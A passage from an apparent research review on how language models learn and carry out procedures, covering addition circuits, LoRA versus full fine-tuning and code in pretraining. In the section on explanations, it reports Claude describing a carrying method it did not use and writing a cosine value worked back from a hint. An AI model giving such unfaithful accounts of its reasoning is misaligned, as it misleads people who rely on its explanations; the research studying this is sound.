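The revised version tests a different kind of procedure, generating text from a grammar. A *context-free grammar* is a set of replacement rules. For example, suppose S can become either "tal" or "mip S dro". Starting from S, the rules can produce "tal", "mip tal dro" and "mip mip tal dro dro", among other strings. They can't produce "mip mip tal dro", because they add a "dro" with every "mip".

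The researchers used 200 grammars, and both curricula again worked better than training on all the data mixed together. A grammar has many correct outputs, whereas Tarn(11) has only one, so the result suggests that PBB isn't limited to calculating a single number from a short Python function.

Grammars also need a different kind of test, because a model that always answered "tal" would obey the rules but would have learned only one string. A good test would ask for strings of particular lengths, or check that the model can produce many different ones. It could also include strings that look plausible but break a rule, such as those with unequal numbers of "mip" and "dro". A model might produce these if it had learned the vocabulary but not the structure.

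Success with grammars shows that PBB can teach more kinds of output, but it doesn't solve the problem with prose. The grammars, like the functions, use formal notation, in which each symbol has an exact meaning.

### One description for a hundred examples

Cook and colleagues report that one instruction can replace up to 100 execution examples when they fine-tune a model with PBB. In the subtitle of the revised version, this becomes "worth 100 examples", without the "up to". The comparison resembles the effective sample size that Nguyen and colleagues calculated for prompts, except that here the instruction and the examples change the model's weights.

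The figure doesn't include the cost of the first stage. With 100 practised functions and 30 executions each, the model needs 3,000 worked examples and 100 definitions before it can learn efficiently from new ones. If it then reads n new definitions, and each replaces 100 examples, the number of examples replaced for each training item used is

100n / (3,100 + n).

This formula counts a definition as one item and assumes the best case for every new procedure:

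| New procedures | Examples replaced | Items used, including practice | Examples replaced per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3,100 | 3,131 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 4,100 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 13,100 | 76 |

For the 100 read-only functions in the main experiment, the ratio would therefore be about 3 to 1. It approaches 100 to 1 only when a developer teaches very many procedures after the same practice. The cipher results make it more plausible that the same practice could serve so many procedures, because practice on Leetcode helped with quite different functions. If each new area needed its own practice, the ratio would be much lower.

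A model may also read a single description many times. With 20 templates and five passes through the data, it would see the same code 100 times if each pass used every template. Generating these variations automatically takes almost no human effort, but each one adds to the cost of training.

The ratio also depends on how well a model learns from examples. Someone who knows that a function has the form ax + b can find a and b from two cases. Someone who knew Tarn's general form would need two even and two odd cases. If a model needs 100, that reflects the inefficiency of fine-tuning as much as the quality of the description. Some short procedures are even harder to learn from cases, such as deciding whether a hidden selection of digits in a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Gradient-based training can fail at this even with a very large number of examples, so no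 single ratio could apply to all procedures.

The ratio also doesn't measure how accurate the model becomes. Reading a definition and training on 100 examples may give the same accuracy, but both may still leave the model far from reliable, and more examples may keep helping when more copies of the definition do not. The cipher model trained on examples had the higher peak accuracy. Executing a definition learned in training also remained less reliable than executing one in the prompt, so it is normally better to include the definition in the prompt if it is available and there is enough space.

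Replacing examples may not matter much for a Python function, because anyone with the source code can run it to produce thousands of correct examples with almost no effort. It is more useful when examples are hard to produce, as with a legal rule that an expert has to apply by hand. Those rules are usually written in prose, and PBB has worked least well on prose.

*Program-as-Weights* uses a separate "compiler" model with 4 billion weights instead of training on each description. The compiler reads a specification in ordinary language and produces an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights for a smaller model whose own weights stay fixed. This is closer to partial evaluation, because the compiler processes the specification once and the smaller model can then handle any number of inputs without the specification.

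According to the paper, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, using these adapters, matches a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model that has the instructions in its prompt, and needs about one fiftieth of the memory. The tasks are deliberately "fuzzy", such as repairing badly formatted data or picking out important lines in a computer's log, and don't test exact procedures like Tarn. The compiler itself was trained on 10 million examples.

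## What the model computes when it carries out a procedure

A model that answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59 may not have added the way a school textbook describes. The textbook method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 1, 3 and 5 to get 9. Training doesn't favour this method, because any method that produces 95 lowers the loss equally well. To find out which method a model uses, researchers have to study the numbers inside the network while it works. Most of this research is on addition, because the answer is often a single token and the model can produce it without writing any steps.

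### Changing the numbers inside the network

Each layer passes on a set of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The activations at the last token, here the equals sign, determine the answer, so attention layers have to bring information about the two numbers in the problem to that token.

Researchers can train a simple classifier to read the answer from these activations. Its success shows where the information is available, but the model might not use it. *Activation patching* is a stronger test because it changes the computation. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the output of one component, and substitutes it for that component's output on a different prompt. If the answer changes, that component's output helps determine it.

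In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used patching on four models, including GPT-J and Meta's Llama3-8B. For example, they inserted activations from "21 + 17 =" into a run on "226 − 68 =", one component at a time. A few attention components copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the network did most of the remaining computation. In Llama3-8B, a classifier could extract the answer at that token from layer 16 onwards.

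Researchers call a set of components that does a particular job a *circuit*. To check that they had the right one, the researchers replaced the activations of every other component with averages, which removes any information about the particular sum. They then calculated

faithfulness = (c − e) / (m − e),

where m measures how strongly the full model favours the correct answer, c is the same measure with only the circuit working normally, and e is the measure with everything averaged. A circuit that did as well as the full model would score 1, and theirs averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations.

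### A bag of heuristics

Each MLP layer contains thousands of *neurons*, units that respond to some inputs by raising or lowering the scores of possible answers. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for arithmetic. Most of these responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a single feature of the problem, such as whether the first number was even.

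Such neurons can together identify an answer that none of them calculates. Suppose that for 36 + 59 one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 90 to 99, another raises those of odd numbers, and a third raises those of numbers ending in 5. Two neurons raise the score of 91 and two raise that of 85, but only 95 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics* and describe it as something between an algorithm and memorised answers.

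Their software assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of pattern. The experiments that switched neurons off are better evidence, because the criterion for assigning a neuron was fairly loose: it only had to overlap with the expected pattern by more than 60%. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. A drop of 29 points makes sense if other neurons also support each answer. When the researchers switched off neurons of several types that all fitted a particular problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

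The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where there were too few. On the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. For instance, a neuron that detects whether the first number is even may activate for most even numbers but not for 226. Such gaps could help explain why models do better on familiar numbers, though the study did not test this.

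Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training show the heuristics accumulating gradually, with no sign that the model first used another method and then abandoned it. The analysis starts with the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, about a sixth of the way through training, so the model could have used a different method before then.

These models also treat a number such as 226 as a single token, so they would have to extract its digits before using the textbook method, which works on each digit separately. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a separate token for each digit might use a different method.

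### Addition by rotation

A second account of addition came from work on much smaller networks. In *modular addition*, numbers wrap round when they reach a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A network can do this by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

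In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described small one-layer networks that had learned to do modular addition in this way. The networks learned from solved sums, without anyone programming in angles or trigonometry, so a general algorithm can emerge from examples alone. But Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same task learned a different method. The researchers called it the Pizza algorithm to contrast it with the Clock.

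Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that larger models trained on ordinary text also use the Clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The activations for these numbers followed repeating patterns, with strong cycles of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers therefore approximated the activations for each number *a* with combinations of nine values. One is *a* itself, and the others are

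cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair gives a position on a circle that *a* goes round once every T steps. Moving round a circle while also advancing along a line traces a helix, so the researchers call this a *generalised helix*. The following table shows how far round each circle the two numbers in 36 + 59 are, leaving out complete turns:

| Cycle (T) | 36 | 59 | Sum | What this reveals about the answer |
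|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It ends in 95 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle for last digits and opposite each other on the circle for odd and even, so the model can use these smaller circles to correct the error.

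Adding angles is harder for a network than it sounds, because the activations hold sines and cosines and not the angles themselves. One way to do it is with the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

On the circle for last digits, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The identity gives (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −1, which is the cosine of 180°, the position of the digit 5.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched in the helix's approximation of a number's activations instead of the real ones. Patching in the real activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09.

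GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. Attention components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, which is the central step of the algorithm. They suspect that it uses identities like the one above, but they have evidence only of its inputs and outputs.

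GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right, so it doesn't execute the Clock perfectly. Llama3.1-8B got 98% right, but the helix for the sum explained less of its behaviour. The researchers accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

The helix also explains other operations less completely. The general-purpose summary worked better than the helix when models had to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or multiply by 1.5. Tarn requires both halving and tripling, so a good explanation of how a model adds would cover only part of how it carries out Tarn.

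### Rough size and last digit

A third account comes from two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports most of the results. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, built from 30 million units called *features*. A feature corresponds to one recognisable concept more often than a neuron does. They then traced which features affected which others on a given prompt.

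For 36 + 59, the features formed separate pathways that worked in parallel:

- One pathway estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
- Another worked out the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

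Neither result is enough by itself. The numbers ending in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and the closest to 92 is 95. This works only if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, so the model would answer 85, which is wrong by exactly 10. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so the two methods can produce the same mistake.

The full analysis in *Circuit Tracing* is slightly more complicated, with a third pathway of intermediate precision between these two. It also explains why the model needs a lookup table. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature were active for every pair of digits that sums to 5. Let f(a, b) be its total for the pair a and b, which is positive when the feature is active. Because f only adds a contribution from each digit,

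f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A model can avoid this by first detecting particular combinations, such as 6 with 9, and then grouping those that share an answer. Computing even the last digit of a sum therefore takes at least two sequential steps.

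The researchers tested the pathways by suppressing features in the real model. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the last digit was disrupted but the estimate of size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The 8 could be explained as the last digit of 9 + 9, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, and the model answered 91.

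The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't mention addition. In one academic reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number equals the number of years since 1959, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model evidently uses the same feature to add in a reference as in a maths question, which is a form of generality, even though the feature covers only one pair of digits.

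### How far the accounts disagree

The first two accounts contradict each other on whether models add with an algorithm. The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But the accounts agree on much of the mechanism. In both, attention copies the numbers to the last token, where MLP layers produce the sum.

They may also be describing the same neurons in different terms. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 can be described as a heuristic, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, as it would if the neuron were tuned to one position on the T = 10 circle. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to the most important neurons as combinations of waves with the same four cycles. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations preserved about 75% of the performance, so the waves capture most, but not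 all, of what these neurons respond to.

Anthropic's pathways also correspond quite well to the circles. The last-digit pathway plays the same role as the T = 10 circle, and the size estimate the same role as the T = 100 circle and the straight line. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. They also found important features that don't fit the Clock, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, which don't recur at regular intervals.

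*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports a similar division, in which models use slow cycles to estimate the size of an answer and fast cycles to determine details such as whether it is odd or even. However, it attributes the fast cycles mainly to attention layers, whereas in GPT-J the MLP layers do most of the combining. This difference may be a result of training, since the paper's main analysis used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition.

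The remaining disagreement is over whether these parts amount to an algorithm. If a model had a neuron for every range and every last digit, the bag of heuristics would always give the right answer, and there would be little reason not to call it an algorithm. Real models have gaps, and the bag of heuristics better explains why a model fails on particular sums, while the Clock probably describes well how the successful parts of the same model fit together. None of the three accounts resembles the textbook method, because none involves carrying a 1.

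### Describing one method and using another

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had got the answer. It described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens. But when they traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, with separate pathways for the sum's size and its last digit.

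The model therefore described one procedure correctly but used another. The researchers attribute this to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned how people explain addition from human explanations in its training data. Training on text that contains sums shaped the pathways it uses to add, and nothing required those pathways to match the explanation.

Claude could state a method for addition and could also add, but the first ability didn't explain the second. This is a different failure from that of Ryle's bad chess player, who can recite the rules of good play but can't play well. Evidently, a model can have both declarative and procedural knowledge of the same task without either depending on the other.

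The finding also affects how testers should interpret a model's explanations of its own answers. Suppose a model has trained on the definition of Tarn and on many solved cases. After answering 12 for Tarn(11), it might quote the rule for odd numbers even though the answer came from patterns it learned from the solved cases. Testers would not discover this by asking the model how it got the answer.

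The tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the features don't capture everything the model does, so the part they miss could still involve carrying. The suppression results make it unlikely that carrying is the main method, because changing the last digit left the estimate of size mostly unaffected. In the textbook method, changing the units can change the carry and therefore the tens.

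### Why direct answers run out of steps

When a model answers directly, it must do all the work in one pass through its layers. A step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers is the same for longer prompts and harder questions, so it limits how many steps the model can do in sequence.

In practice, the limit is much lower than the number of layers. GPT-J doesn't finish computing a sum until about layer 18 of 28. To add another number to the result, it would need later layers that can also add. Each layer has its own weights, so later layers can't necessarily add just because layers 14 to 18 can.

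Models can still do some steps in sequence. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that it used the state as an intermediate result, although it also had a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues also cite work in which models failed at two-step questions because the first fact became available only after the layers that could have used it. Dai and colleagues found signs of a similar problem when they copied activations between layers.

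A model can sometimes avoid a long sequence. It can add eight numbers in three rounds instead of seven steps by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Some procedures also have a formula that replaces many steps. Applying Tarn to an even number always gives another even number, so for an even x of 2 or more, applying Tarn n times gives

3ⁿ × (x − 2) + 2.

Starting from 14, two applications give 9 × 12 + 2 = 110, the same result as going through 38. A model that had learned this formula would not need a separate set of layers for each application. The definition of Tarn doesn't include the formula, so a model given only the definition would have to derive it. For procedures without such a shortcut, a model with a fixed number of layers will run out of layers if the procedure is applied enough times.

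Writing the steps down removes this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. If GPT-J writes 50 tokens, the last can depend on as many as 50 × 28 = 1,400 layers in sequence. Once the model has written that Tarn(21) is 17, the 17 is available in the same form as a number in the prompt. The layers that applied Tarn the first time can then apply it again, so the model doesn't need another copy of Tarn in later layers.

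If retrieving a function's definition takes most of a model's layers, few are left to carry it out. This would explain why Cook and colleagues' models could answer directly about some short functions they knew only from code, but did better when they wrote out the steps.

However, the steps a model writes are not always the ones that produce its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, with a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The researchers found no sign that it had calculated a cosine, and traced the 0.8 to the hint, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, Claude correctly calculated 8 whatever the hint suggested. A chain of thought that quotes Tarn's definition and works through it is therefore good evidence of recall then execute only if changing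 a written step also changes what follows.

### Which weights learn facts and which learn procedures

The research on addition mostly examines models that have already been trained. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead tested which parts of a model learn best when it has to memorise something and which learn best when it has to carry out a procedure. They compared MLP layers with two parts of attention. The *query and key* weights determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the *value and output* weights determine what information it takes from them.

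The researchers first trained a small model with 25 million weights to memorise random sequences of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and to carry out breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points by visiting all the nearest ones first. The model then learned either new random sequences or depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before turning back. In this second stage, the researchers trained only one set of weights at a time and froze the others.

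Attention weights were better for learning the new search procedure. Training either the query and key weights or the value and output weights gave about 91.2% accuracy on new networks, compared with 90.5% for the MLP layers. That difference is small, but the MLP layers have almost four times as many weights as either attention set. With equal numbers of trainable weights, the MLP layers reached only about 86%. The MLP layers were clearly better at memorising, storing up to 2.8 bits per trained weight, compared with 2.3 for the value and output weights and 1.5 for the query and key weights.

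The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary language model. Its procedural tasks included predicting the output of a program in the prompt:

| Weights trained | Accuracy on programs | Old facts kept after learning to run programs | New facts learned in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 29.4% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| Value and output | 29.2% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
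| MLP | 21.1% | 6.8% | 92.2% |

The second column of percentages shows that learning a procedure can damage a model's memory, and that the damage depends on which weights change. After the small model's value and output weights were trained on depth-first search, it could recall only 19% of the memorised sequences, fewer than after training the MLP layers. But when the new training data included 1% of the old sequences, the figure rose to about 76%. Because the sequences were random, training on so few could not have taught the model the rest again, so the rest must still have been in its weights but inaccessible.

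This may help explain why supervised practice mostly failed in Cook and colleagues' experiments when it came after training on the definitions. Practising on Blaankle could have made Tarn's definition harder to retrieve without erasing it. Researchers could test this by including a few of the old definitions in the practice data, or by training only the query and key weights during practice.

MLP layers can help carry out procedures as well as hold facts. In GPT-J, they did most of the computation for addition, and the small models that Shinnick and colleagues trained also gained more on addition from transferred MLP layers than from transferred attention. Searching a network mostly involves finding the right items earlier in the text, which attention does, whereas addition mostly involves transforming two numbers once they are in the same place. Which weights are most useful probably depends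 on the operations a procedure needs. Tarn needs little searching if its definition is already in the weights, so it may be closer to addition.

The models in these experiments learned their procedures from examples of execution. Even Qwen's programs, which were descriptions in the prompt, came with their correct outputs during training. It is therefore still unknown how a model gets from a definition it has only read in training to a correct answer.

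Patching could help answer this. A researcher could use a model that has read the code for Tarn but no solved cases, and that answers Tarn(11) directly. If the model retrieves the rule internally and then applies it, its activations should contain a representation of the 7 in `x // 2 + 7`. Replacing it with a representation of a 5, taken from another function of the same form, should change the answer from 12 to 10. The same change should lower the answers for other odd inputs by 2 and leave the answers for even inputs unchanged.

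## Choosing between descriptions, code and examples as training data

Suppose a company wants a model to apply its written refund rules without having them in every prompt. If the model can follow the rules when they are in the prompt, the company has to choose what to train it on. It can use the rules in prose, the rules rewritten as code, solutions that a stronger model produces by following the rules, or a mixture. The table compares these options, but it is only a rough guide because it combines separate experiments and some guesswork.

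| Train on | Cost | Reliability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in prose | Lowest: one text and its paraphrases | Low for new procedures | The model recites a rule but doesn't follow it |
| Rules as code | Someone has to make every rule exact, and the model needs practice on other functions | Moderate for short functions | Errors build up on long functions, especially in direct answers |
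| A stronger model's solutions | Generating and checking a solution for every case | High near the cases covered | Gaps between the cases, and copied mistakes |
| A mixture | The sum of its parts | Probably the highest, but little tested | The model may rely on the examples and ignore the rule in rare cases |

Running Tarn's code produces worked examples, but refund rules can't be run in the same way because no simple program can decide whether a delay was "unreasonable". A stronger model can try to work through refund cases, but it will make mistakes, and a model trained on its solutions may learn those mistakes.

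Checking the solutions reduces the number of errors in the training data. If the stronger model gets each step of a ten-step rule right 98% of the time, about 18% of its solutions will contain an error (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A check that rejects nine in ten of the faulty solutions and none of the good ones would leave about 2% of the training data wrong. Automatic tests can check code, but a person may have to check refund decisions, which could easily cost more than generating the solutions.

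### Solutions from a stronger model

Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *From Execution to Capability*, tested this option on SciCode, a set of 80 scientific programming problems divided into 338 steps. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, attempt 35 of the problems several times. Another model compared the successful attempts with the failed ones and wrote short procedures for avoiding common mistakes. One is to check that two arrays have compatible dimensions before combining them. These procedures are more like checklists than like the definition of Tarn, because they help a model avoid errors but don't determine the answer.

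A Qwen model with 27 billion weights solved 17 of the 80 problems with the procedures in its prompt and 12 without them. The 9B model solved 7 either way. The researchers call this difference an *abstraction–execution gap*, meaning that a description helps a model only if the model can turn it into concrete steps.

They then had the 27B model write solutions with the procedures in its prompt, and trained the 9B model on the problems and the finished code, without the procedures. For comparison, they trained another copy of the 9B model on solutions that the 27B model had written without the procedures. The 9B model solved 8.75% of the problems before training, 13.75% after training on the ordinary solutions and 20% after training on the procedure-guided ones.

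These percentages cover all 80 problems, which had different roles in the study. Converted into whole problems, the results are:

| 9B model | 35 source problems | 15 problems used for development | 30 held-out problems | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Ordinary solutions | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Procedure-guided solutions | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

Some of the training examples came from the 35 source problems, and the researchers used the next 15 to choose between versions of the procedures and of the model, so only the last 30 show how well the model does on new problems. The model solved one more of those 30 after training on the procedure-guided solutions than after training on the ordinary ones.

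A difference of one problem is no evidence either way. With 3 correct answers out of 30, the model's true success rate could plausibly be between 2% and 27%, and with 2 out of 30, between 1% and 22%. Telling a true rate of 10% from one of 6.7% would take roughly a thousand problems for each model, or fewer if both models answered the same ones. Even the gap of five across all 80 problems could be chance. In the most favourable case, the guided model solved everything the other one did plus five more. If the models were equally good, all five of those problems would favour the same model about 6% of the time.

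The results on the smaller steps don't support the claim. On the held-out problems, the 9B model completed 41 of 140 steps before training, about 37 after training on the ordinary solutions and about 39 after training on the guided ones. Dong and colleagues call the held-out gain "positive but modest" and note that the guided training set was slightly larger (2,095 examples against 1,985). Their method is sensible, but it is still unclear whether it teaches a small model more than ordinary solutions do.

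In the study, putting the procedures back into the prompt after training made both trained copies worse, especially the guided copy. A company that trains a model on solved refund cases should therefore test it with and without the rules in the prompt, since adding them could make it worse.

### Changing all the weights or only a few

A developer also has to decide how much of the model to change. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts every weight. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each table of weights. If a table W has m rows and n columns, LoRA replaces it with

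W + BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the *rank*. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 holds about 4.2 million weights, but at rank 16, B and A together hold only 65,536. LoRA therefore needs far less memory, at the price of restricting which corrections the model can learn.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that this restriction makes LoRA a poor choice for procedures with many steps and branches. They drew flowcharts for travel booking (14 boxes), Zoom support (14 boxes) and insurance claims (55 boxes). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote conversations that followed paths through each flowchart, and the researchers trained Qwen models with 3 or 8 billion weights on those conversations. The models never saw the flowcharts, so they had to learn each procedure from worked examples.

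Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played the customer in 200 new conversations for each trained model and scored them from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations separately. These are the average scores for carrying out the procedure correctly:

| Procedure | Judge | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (3B model) | Claude | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
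| Zoom support (8B) | Claude | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance (8B) | Claude | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

Full fine-tuning won every comparison with both judges. On travel, the LoRA models ended at least 95% of conversations, but they skipped decisions or ended too early. The completion rate alone would not have revealed these errors.

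The size of the advantage is much less certain. Claude wrote the training conversations, played the customer and gave the main scores, so its biases could have affected the result at every stage. The gap between rank 32 and full fine-tuning on insurance, averaged over all five scoring criteria, was 2.17 points when Claude scored the conversations and 0.85 when GPT-4.1 did. On Zoom support, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.22. A program that compared each conversation with the flowchart would be a better judge than either model of whether the procedure was followed.

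Dennis and colleagues also report that LoRA falls furthest behind on the most complex procedure, insurance. This holds at rank 32 with Claude as the judge, but at rank 128 the average gap was larger for travel than for insurance with both judges (2.25 against 1.93 points with Claude, and 1.29 against 0.66 with GPT-4.1). The travel model was smaller than the insurance model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a procedure's complexity from the effect of model size.

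Their explanation comes from the changes that full fine-tuning made to the weights. They measured how much of each change a correction of a given rank could reproduce at best. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the change in its independent directions, from strongest to weakest, the best correction of rank r captures the share

(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

At rank 128, this share averaged only 43% to 51%. The researchers conclude that no learning rate or training method could make LoRA perform adequately at that rank.

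That conclusion doesn't follow, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so LoRA doesn't have to reproduce the change full fine-tuning made. Much of that change may also have no effect on the procedure. The direct test would be to reduce the full change to rank 128 and see whether the model can still book a trip. It would also help to measure the changes after training on something other than a procedure, such as a writing style, because those might have just as high a rank.

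The comparison may also have been unfair to LoRA. The researchers used only one learning rate for it. They chose the best version of the fully fine-tuned model by its loss on held-out conversations, but say only that the LoRA travel models were trained for 20 passes through the data. In a separate analysis, LoRA's held-out loss was lowest after three passes and then rose. If the LoRA scores come from the end of training, the models had probably overfitted, which could also explain why higher ranks did worse on travel.

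In the same analysis, LoRA at rank 32 reached a lower best held-out loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89) but carried out the booking procedure worse. Training on a definition can lower the loss without teaching a model to execute it, and apparently the same can happen with worked examples. Most of the words in a travel conversation are polite and predictable, so a model can predict them well and still take the wrong branch of the procedure.

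Three of the four researchers work at a company, i14, and the team's companion paper presents full fine-tuning as a cheap replacement for more elaborate systems, so an independent replication would be valuable. Until then, it seems reasonable to try LoRA first, with several learning rates, and to check each conversation's path as well as its ending. The small adapters in *Program-as-Weights* worked on short, loosely defined tasks, so added weights can hold at least some kinds of procedure.

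### Code in pretraining

Most people who want to teach a model a single procedure start with a model someone else pretrained. The amount of code in its pretraining data still matters to them, because it may be why models learn more from code than from prose in fine-tuning. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that an influence-function analysis linked to reasoning, but researchers would have to pretrain models on different mixtures to find out what happens with less code.

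*To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports on 64 models pretrained at Cohere, each with 470 million or 2.8 billion weights. Some trained only on text, and some on equal amounts of code and text throughout. Others started with code, or with an equal mixture, and then switched to data that was 90% text. The researchers tested the models on 11 sets of questions about reasoning in ordinary language and two sets about general knowledge.

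On reasoning, the smaller model that began with pure code scored 8.8% higher than the text-only model, the one that began with the equal mixture scored 8.2% higher, and the one that kept that mixture throughout scored only 3.2% higher. These are relative gains, so 8.2% would raise a score of 50 to about 54. On general knowledge, the model that began with the mixture scored 4.1% higher than the text-only model and 21% higher than the one that began with pure code, so the pure-code model must have scored about 14% below the text-only one.

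The quality of the code mattered too. Replacing code from the web with a set of generated and formally verified Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9% and programming scores by 44%. Most organisations can't run experiments like these, because a single run with a 2.8-billion-weight model took 13,824 chip-hours.

A second study reported less favourable results. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained two series of models with 374 million weights each. In the first, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens in total, so more code meant less text. In the second, every model was trained on the same 132 billion tokens of text, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They trained five models on each mixture, which makes it less likely that the results reflect lucky runs.

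Code helped most when the answer had a formal structure. In one task, the models had to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a notation that marks who did what. The hardest questions put familiar phrases in new positions. In a version with simplified notation, the trend line for these questions rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to pure code in the first series, and by 16.5 in the second. The second figure is an extrapolation, because that series stopped at 50% code.

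Petty and colleagues found that training on code made models better at putting the right words in the right roles, which is much closer to following a rule than closing brackets is. Code made almost no difference to how often the brackets balanced, so bracket-matching doesn't explain the improvement. Code also helped with arithmetic, especially on longer numbers. When the total amount of data was fixed, arithmetic scores peaked at 40% to 50% code.

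However, the models with more code were less accurate at turning active sentences into passive ones and at answering simple factual questions, such as how many legs a horse has. Across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks in the first series, code significantly widened the spread of results and raised the best quarter, but the change in the average was not statistically significant. The paper's discussion describes an overall improvement, which is a stronger claim than this test supports.

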